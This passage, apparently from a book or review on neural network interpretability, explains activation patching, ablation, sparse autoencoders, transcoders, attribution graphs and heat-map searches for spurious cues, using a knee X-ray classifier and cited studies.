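This distorts the results of a common way to simplify a layer, keeping only the principal components that vary most. With only two components, one of these networks still got the easy feature perfectly right, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until it had at least four. Yet the network was using the hard feature, because Lampinen and colleagues could reverse its output for either feature by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, and the hard one needed a smaller shift.

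In the knee classifier, a bright tag is probably easier to compute than a narrowed joint. A plot of the two main components might therefore separate the films neatly by tag even if the diagnosis depended equally on tag and joint. A subtler spurious cue might not show up in the plot. The engineer can't simply correct for the bias towards easy features, because it varies between networks. Plain convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature of the objects they had to classify. ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, favoured shape in the same test, although they too learned colour first.

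### Ablation and patching, step by step

Suppose the knee classifier's last hidden layer has one unit for the tag and one for a narrowed joint, each either 0 or 1, and that it reports arthritis if this score is positive:

score = 3 × tag + 2 × joint − 2

A healthy knee with a tag scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier wrongly reports arthritis. To ablate the tag unit, the engineer runs the same film again with that unit set to 0. The score falls to −2 and the diagnosis changes, so the error on this film depends on the tag unit. Ablating the joint unit instead leaves the score at 1.

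For activation patching, she needs two films that differ only in the tag, such as the original and a copy with the tag painted out:

1. Run the classifier on the copy and store its activations, (0, 0). The score is −2.
2. Run it on the original. The activations are (1, 0) and the score is 1.
3. Run the original again, but replace the tag unit's activation with the stored 0. The score becomes −2, so this unit accounts for the whole difference between the films.
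4. Do the same with the joint unit. The score stays at 1.

The two methods agree here only because the tag unit is 0 when there is no tag. If it were 5 with a tag and 4 without, and the score used 3 × (tag − 4), setting it to 0 would lower every film's score by at least 12. Even badly arthritic knees would then be scored as healthy. Patching would insert a 4, which is a value the unit takes on films without a tag. For the same reason, many researchers ablate a unit by replacing its activation with an average or with its activation on another input, instead of with 0.

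### When a patch opens a new route

In a real network, the tag may not have its own unit, so researchers often patch a direction instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example has three hidden units. If *x* is 1 for a film with a tag and 0 for one without, it works like this:

hidden layer = (x, 0, x)
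output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the tag to the output. The first records it but connects to nothing, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every real film. We can patch from a tagged film, (1, 0, 1), into an untagged one, (0, 0, 0), along the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two films differ by 1/√2 in this direction, so the patch adds 1/√2 times *v* and gives (½, ½, 0). The output is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly as for a tagged film. The patch produced this output by switching on the second unit, which no real film does, and left the third unit unchanged. An inspector who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that *v* carries the tag.

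Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in such a simple linear network, since rotating its axes would turn *v* into the normal route. They found a more convincing case in GPT-2. The model read sentences in which, say, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something over, and it had to name the recipient (Mary). The researchers patched in activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared.

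| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All the neurons in one MLP block | −8% |
| A learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part most similar to that unused part | 127.5% |

A direction inside the block seemed to carry the order of the names, although the block as a whole did not. Most of the effect vanished when the part of that direction with no connection to the output was removed, as the three-unit example would predict. The direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers have disputed how common the illusion is in practice. The problem can also arise with directions that are not learned. *Addressing divergent representations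 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes flips the decision through a unit that no natural input activates.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a patch is small enough for the network to behave almost linearly, the effects of patching directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest have the opposite effect, so a larger effect is a simple warning sign. In the three-unit example, patching the first two units completely has no effect, because the direction *v* raises the output by 1 and the direction at right angles to it, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), lowers it by 1.

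They also found that the usual way of training directions encourages this, because it rewards larger effects. In one small language model, a learned direction just before the output changed the verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing all the activations there. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. So an unusually strong result from a learned direction is no better evidence than a modest one.

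### When a backup hides a feature

Ablation can also make an important unit look useless. Suppose the knee classifier has a second tag unit in a later layer, which turns on only if the film has a tag and the first tag unit is off. Both units have a weight of 3. For the healthy knee with a tag, removing the first unit turns on the second, so the score stays at 1. Removing only the second has no effect because it was already off. The score drops to −2 only if the engineer removes both. If she tests one unit at a time, she will wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't depend on the tag.

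McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they ablated the attention component of layer 18 on a factual prompt, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer and made up for part of the loss. Randomly switching off units during training leads some networks to learn backups, but this model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found self-repair in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot the original effect, and it varied so much between prompts that an inspector cannot apply a fixed correction. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), it is still unclear why models have this capacity.

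One remedy is to look for backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main component, then searches for others whose own removal now matters more than before. Its results agreed with separate measurements of self-repair in 11 of 12 test cases. But the inspector must already know the main component.

If the engineer already suspects the tag, a more basic safeguard is to paste it onto real films, as Adebayo and colleagues did. This changes the input to every route at once, including any backups, without forcing a hidden layer into an artificial state, but it doesn't show where in the network the tag has its effect. For claims about location, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends showing that patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and all three results hold for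 new examples. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, similarly rate a successful intervention as only moderate evidence until researchers have also tested for alternative routes.

### How often do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions, such as that a patch doesn't activate a dormant route. They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, patching, probes and sparse autoencoders. None had a section listing its assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four mentioned none. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. Only two clearly distinguished such a score from a causal claim, and both were critiques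 of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

In a second audit, two people independently classified 30 papers. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and they judged that 19 to 26 papers had substituted a score for an argument, depending on how strictly their disagreements were settled. This audit is less informative than the first because the two coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would not normally include a section on assumptions, and because they agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. But in the first audit a single person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they do not claim that the figures represent the whole field. A paper can also test an assumption without listing it in a separate section.

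## Can a second model separate features that overlap?

Probes and TCAV test only properties that an inspector has already thought of. To find features that nobody has named, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a layer's activations, without labels. Superposition works when each input involves only a few features, and under that same condition, patterns across millions of inputs may reveal the overlapping directions. Much of the field worked on this idea from 2023 to 2025, with mixed results.

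### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input under some restriction. Here the input is *x*, the list of a layer's activations. The network has to rebuild it from a few directions in a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a version that works like this (in simplified notation):

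1. The encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of weights and b and cᵢ are constants.
2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise this loss:

   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily the use of an entry is penalised. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy *x* perfectly with almost any set of directions. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The network under study never changes.

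The small X-ray layer from earlier stores a tag as (1, 0), a bone spur as (−½, √3/2) and a metal screw as (−½, −√3/2). Suppose an autoencoder has learned these three directions and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with all constants at zero and λ at 0.2. For a film with only a tag, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0, as before. The copy is exact, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

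The penalty also trains the encoder to give strengths that are too low. If the encoder gave the tag a strength of 0.9 instead of the correct 1, the loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19. Newer designs are meant to avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest entries for each input. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry and leaves anything above it unchanged.

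The choice of *k* can greatly affect how many features a TopK autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. The TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when *k* was 20, but only 23.4% when *k* was 50.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They first tried to avoid using a second network by training the transformer to use few neurons at a time, but this failed even when only one neuron could be active.

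Training can favour a neuron with two meanings even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose a model uses one on/off neuron to predict four equally common words. If the neuron detects only the first word, the model can identify the word in a quarter of cases and has three equally likely options in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron detects the first two words without distinguishing them, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss falls to ln 2 = 0.69.

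They then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the MLP block, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The median entry scored 12 on the 14-point scale, compared with 0 for the median neuron. Holding an entry at a high strength made the model write text that matched it. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's copy damaged the model's predictions less than deleting the block did. The damage was 21% as large with 4,096 entries and 5.5% as large with the largest dictionary.

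Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They extracted up to 34 million entries from its middle layer. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and they could use entries to steer what the model wrote. Researchers usually call the entries "features", which implies that the dictionary matches what the network represents, but neither project had a true list to check it against.

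### How much does the dictionary miss?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from a known list of features and trained four current sparse autoencoder designs on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations fairly well, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary's entries match the true features.

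In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests to a language model. Probes trained on an autoencoder's copy of the model's activations did markedly worse on new kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations, so the copy apparently lacked relevant information.

The error also complicates experiments. If a researcher weakens one entry and passes the copy on to the rest of the network, the output changes both because of her edit and because of everything the copy lacks. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the original error back, so that the activations change only along the edited entry:

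new x = x + (new fᵢ − old fᵢ)dᵢ

### Entries that split or absorb one another

A larger dictionary can split the features of a smaller one as well as add missing ones. In a dictionary of 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 entries there were three, each covering part of what the single entry had covered, and with 16,384 there were many more. Another dictionary had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The team called this feature splitting and thought it fairly harmless, since a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a large one.

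A larger dictionary can make a general concept harder to find. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Using a transcoder, a related method that imitates what an MLP block computes, they looked for a dictionary entry that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the larger the dictionary, the less general its entries were.

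In the related problem of absorption, a specific entry replaces a general one in some cases, and the general entry stops responding to them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an entry for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The X-ray layer shows why training can favour this. A film with both a tag and a spur has the activations (½, √3/2). The three-entry dictionary gives the tag and the spur strengths of ½ each, and its copy of the activations has a squared error of ¼. Even a perfect encoder, which gave both their true strength of 1, would incur a penalty of 0.4.

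Now add a fourth entry that points directly at (½, √3/2), and change every strength to ReLU(2dᵢ·x − 1), so that weak readings disappear.

| Film | Three entries | Loss | Four entries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | tag 1 | 0.20 | tag 1 | 0.20 |
| Spur only | spur 1 | 0.20 | spur 1 | 0.20 |
| Tag and spur | tag ½, spur ½ | 0.45 | "tag with spur" 1 | 0.20 |

The new dictionary is better by its own measure, but its tag entry is now off on every film that shows both a tag and a spur. An engineer who used that entry to collect tagged films would miss these. Since spurs are a sign of arthritis, the tag would also look less connected with the disease than it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive entry does not mean the information is absent.

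Some newer designs reduce the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, so the smallest has to keep the general entries. Smith and colleagues thought this small change substantially reduced absorption.

### Different runs and untrained networks

If the entries were the network's own features, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values and found that most of the entries did not match, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Matching entries would not prove much, because two runs can contain the same mistake.

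*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the automatic interpretability scores in several settings were similar to those for trained networks. The study suggests that text may already consist of sparse, overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves, or that the random network may create such structure itself. Either way, a high score does not show that an entry reflects something the network learned.

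Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their small transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its entries responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", while most of the others responded to collections of text that the team could not make sense of. The two findings may be compatible. An entry for one token is easy to describe and score, so an average score could stay high even if the more abstract entries had vanished. Researchers therefore have to check what kind of entries produced a good average.

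### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Even without a true list of features, researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder's entries are useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that used a few entries with ordinary probes on the raw activations, over 113 classification tasks. The autoencoder probes did not do better overall. Autoencoders had at first seemed to help in several special cases, but simple methods achieved similar results there too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers, who say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, write that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they worked hard on the simpler methods.

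Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected a probe limited to a few meaningful entries to have an advantage. Such a probe should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that weighs every number in a layer. They trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful. They tested the probes on different collections of prompts, on new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply), and on prompts that merely looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

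| Probe | Training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | fits | nearly perfect |
| One entry | does not fit | much worse |
| About 20 entries | fits | distinctly worse |

Smith and colleagues also trained their autoencoders further on chat data, in case they had lacked examples of conversation, but this closed only about half the gap. They could not tell whether the model has no single feature for harmful intent or the autoencoder had failed to find one. In either case, someone who needs to detect harmful requests would choose a probe.

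Steering shows a similar pattern. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between the average activations for two languages scored 84.5, while a version based on autoencoder entries scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests suit probes, because each test starts from a concept that someone has already defined and labelled, which is exactly the information a supervised method needs. An autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers can use the same dictionary to explore many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when it was trained.

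DeepMind's project gives some support for this. Its first training set took harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the autoencoder's entries quickly revealed formatting differences between the two, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probes. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the differences in other ways given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues also matched the autoencoders' success at finding spurious correlations by using simpler methods. So far, the case for using autoencoders for discovery rests mainly on speed and convenience.

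Lamsiyah and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They recommend a well-tuned probe for a known property and a direction taken straight from the activations for changing an output. They think a sparse autoencoder is more worthwhile when a reusable vocabulary helps with discovery or comparisons across many questions. They also insist that an entry in that vocabulary can be useful even if the network itself doesn't use it. Smith's group gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after its results and other negative findings, but kept them for exploring puzzling failures.

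### From a dictionary to a readable substitute

A dictionary lists what a layer contains at one point, but not how the network computed it or what the network does with it next. A transcoder is meant to fill this gap. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block, with a few active entries in place of thousands of neurons. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

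Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every MLP block from that layer onwards. If aˡ stands for the strengths of the entries at layer *l*, the predicted output of the MLP block in layer *L* is

ŷᴸ = W¹a¹ + W²a² + … + Wᴸaᴸ

where each W holds the directions in which one layer's entries write to layer *L*. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they trained a version with 30 million entries. On average, 235 were active for each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best version had 88 active entries and an error of 11.5%.

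Small errors can add up when every block is replaced. With all its MLP blocks swapped for the substitute, the 18-layer model still gave the same most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (These were prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases were left out.)

### Tracing an answer through the substitute

To explain a single answer, the researchers make the substitute match the original on that prompt. They record the gap between the two at each layer and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and hold them fixed. After that, each entry's input is an ordinary sum of contributions from earlier entries, the words of the prompt and the error nodes:

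contribution of A to B = strength of A × weight from A to B

The result is an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the prompt to the answer. In an invented example, an entry that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" entry, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from a "capital" entry and 1.2 from error nodes, for a total of 5. The 24% that comes from error nodes is unexplained, because no arrows lead into these nodes and nobody can interpret them.

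Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the entries that most influence the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the entries and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar entries by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin", which it could have done by remembering a similar sentence. The graph showed "Dallas" entries activating "Texas" entries, which combined with "capital" entries to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

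The researchers then tested this account in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" entries, the "Texas" entries weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the "say a capital" entries, it gave answers that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the "Texas" entries with "California" entries from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the answer "Sacramento".

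### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, based on their own judgement rather than a measured score. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Some failures come from the fixed attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traces this answer to an entry that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option, because that happened in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

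In other cases, error nodes leave the answer unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Inspectors often most want to understand unusual inputs like this, but a substitute trained on ordinary text is likely to fit them badly. The graphs also leave out inactive entries, which matter when the model gives an answer because something was suppressed.

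A third difficulty is that the substitute can produce the same output as the original through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues changed entries in the substitute, made the corresponding changes in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

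The cross-layer design may lead the substitute model to skip steps that the network takes. If the network computes A, then B from A, then C from B, a cross-layer entry can read A and write directly to the layer where C appears. The substitute then needs no entry for B, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated this in a small logical network whose real circuit was known, and found early signs of it in language models. A direct arrow between two features in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the network computes one directly from the other.

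Labels can still be wrong even when the graph is right. Two-digit addition is one of the few topics that allow a complete check, because Ameisen and colleagues could test each entry against all 10,000 possible sums. They found that they had mislabelled several entries. For example, they had labelled one "the answer ends in 5" when it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

### Transcoder entries that are really neurons

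Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders, cross-layer or not, clearly outperformed neurons with their weak activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski revisited this comparison in October 2026, keeping only the strongest neurons and training a simple linear correction of the block's output. The neurons were then worse than transcoders at reproducing that output but better at preserving the model's predictions. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on what the model does.

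Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many dictionary entries were close copies of neurons. They call an entry a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both closely match those of the same neuron. Neuron features were rare in early layers. In late layers they were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for more than half of all activations.

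To see which entries were stable, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the entries in one that had a close match in the other. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries that recur | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other entries that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
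| 128,000 | 16,500 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

A dictionary thirty times larger thus yielded little more than twice as many stable entries. About half of the recurring entries in the largest dictionary were not neuron features, but any given non-neuron entry was unlikely to recur. Recurring entries accounted for only 30% of activations in the smallest dictionary and 14% in the largest, so most of what an inspector would read on a given token depended on the run.

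A second test measured how closely the transcoder's response to small changes in its input matches the MLP block's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored just as high, while all the other entries together scored about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, the other entries had also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

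This fits the evidence that neurons are more readable than researchers had believed, but transcoders can still be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder entry did so for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron almost never did. In a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with several meanings each, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner entries for the colour. A second model can therefore separate some overlapping meanings, but Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that it is less certain whether the original model uses those separated meanings. Their main tests also covered only dense models, while many current models are mixtures of experts.

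### Features of the data or of the network?

A network's activations depend on its inputs as well as its weights. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders are therefore likely to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the network uses in its computation. In the ultrasound network described earlier, for example, an autoencoder could easily learn an entry for the scanner, although the network's output seemed to depend little on it.

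A layer with two numbers shows what is missing. Let *j* be the narrowing of a knee joint and *e* the exposure of the film:

h₁ = j + e
h₂ = j − e
output = h₁ + h₂ = 2j

The activations vary as much with the exposure as with the joint, so a method that uses only the activations has no basis for treating the two differently. The output weights, both 1, show that the exposure cancels out.

The post gives another example like the "tag with spur" entry. If a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, an autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. It will do so even if later layers read colour and shape separately. In other cases, separate entries for each property may be sparser. But the network need not use the sparsest version, so sparsity cannot show which version it uses.

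In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, some readers objected that one can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which would show that the network in the example does not use exposure. Others thought it would be a great advance to know which concepts a network represents, even if the network divides them up differently. For instance, the combined influence of "red square" and "red circle" should equal that of "red". The writers replied that an intervention helps to check a feature after someone has found it, but cannot easily distinguish the network's own feature from a close neighbour. They agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title says "may be".

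Transcoders use more information than autoencoders because they have to predict what a block does. The writers consider this progress but expect ordinary transcoders to have similar problems. Most transcoder entries were later found to contribute little to matching how a block responds to changes, which is consistent with that expectation.

Their alternative is to take apart the weights, since these contain the network's entire computation. The aim is to find simple components that each do one job, without first decomposing the activations. Apollo Research was working on this when it published the post, and Goodfire's VPD is a later method of the same kind. One obstacle is the number of weights: Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, while its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

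Another reader pointed out that weights alone don't show what a network is distinguishing. The knee classifier's weights might show that the diagnosis depends on a bright patch in one corner of the film, but someone would still have to look at the films to recognise the patch as a hospital's tag.

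## Do these methods reveal a spurious cue that nobody has named in advance?

An engineer who suspects no particular cue needs a method that points her to one. Some researchers have searched ordinary networks and reported what they found. Others have deliberately trained networks to have a fault, shown the networks to people who hadn't been told about it, and measured whether anyone noticed.

Researchers often call a network with such a fault a "Clever Hans". According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the questioner's facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

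### How a heat map works

Most of the tests used heat maps, which colour each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. A tool called LIME alters patches of the image and fits a linear model to the effects on the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the hidden layers. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels:

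share of unit *i* = sum over all units *j* of (zᵢⱼ / Zⱼ) × share of unit *j*

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j* in the next layer, usually its activation times the weight between them, and Zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to *j*. Suppose the knee classifier gives a film a score of 5, with 3 from a tag unit and 2 from a joint unit. If the tag unit gets 90% of its input from the corner with the tag and 10% from the background, and the joint unit gets all its input from the joint, then 2.7 of the score is assigned to the corner, 0.3 to the background and 2 to the joint.

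Making such a map doesn't require interpreting any hidden units, but the map shows only which part of the image influenced the network's output. If it highlights the joint, the network may have responded to a narrowed joint or to the film's exposure at that spot.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME and what became a standard example of a spurious cue. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on the activations of an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

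They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing heat maps for the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

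Nobody had told the students about the snow, so they did discover an unnamed cue. But it was an easy one to find. Almost half of them had suspected it before they saw a heat map, both errors pointed to it, and snow is easy to name. The same students answered before and after seeing the heat maps, so some may have thought of snow just by looking at the photographs again.

In another experiment, the cue was in the data by accident. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly but only 57.3% of websites on the same subjects, because it relied on things like authors' names and message headers. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy on the messages to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on the websites to 69.0%.

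Online workers with no training in machine learning saw which words each version of the classifier relied on, and they were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world. Other workers improved the worse version by deleting words that seemed irrelevant, in three rounds that took less than 11 minutes in total. Both groups succeeded without anyone pointing out the cues to them. But the inputs were words, which people can judge one at a time, and the classifier was not a deep network.

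### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a cue in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and nobody had noticed that the tag went with horses. One classifier's heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting the tag out made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

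The classifier in this well-known case used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a deep network. A deep network trained for the same task relied on the horse and its rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

The deep network had a different fault, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its heat maps by hand. They found it with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

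1. Make an LRP heat map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Pick out the groups that are clearly separate from the rest, and show them to a person.

For aeroplanes, one group of maps was bright along the edges of the image. The network accepted only square images, so a program had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding, and its output changed a great deal when the researchers padded the images differently.

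In this case, a method revealed a cue in a deep network that nobody had named in advance. The program found only that some maps were alike. The researchers recognised the padding, judged that it had nothing to do with aeroplanes, and confirmed by experiment that the network used it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, still describes SpRAy as a way to find shortcuts, and describes a later method that then corrects the network.

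SpRAy suits cues that stay in one place. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, point out that SpRAy takes a good deal of human work and may miss a cue whose shape and position vary from image to image. For example, a hospital tag should produce a clear group if it is always in the same corner, but might not if technicians place it wherever there is room.

### Networks with a planted fault

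Successful searches don't reveal how many cues the searchers missed. To measure that, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks whose faults they knew. The networks estimated children's age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class. For example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class had a tag reading "MGH".

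The researchers pasted the cues onto other images and confirmed which networks relied on a cue and which did not. They had decided in advance which cues were spurious, so they could check the explanations against the truth.

The researchers tested four kinds of heat map by measuring how similar two maps looked. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the figures for knee X-rays, and its "ideal map" highlights only the cue. Three kinds gave similar results, while the fourth, guided backpropagation, differed.

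| Maps compared | Tag: three kinds | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three kinds | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: faulty network on films with the cue, and the ideal map | 0.47–0.51 | 0.76 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.31 |
| Unknown cue: faulty and sound networks on films without the cue | 0.32–0.35 | 0.66 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.67 |
| False alarm: faulty and sound networks on films with the cue | 0.45–0.47 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.58 |

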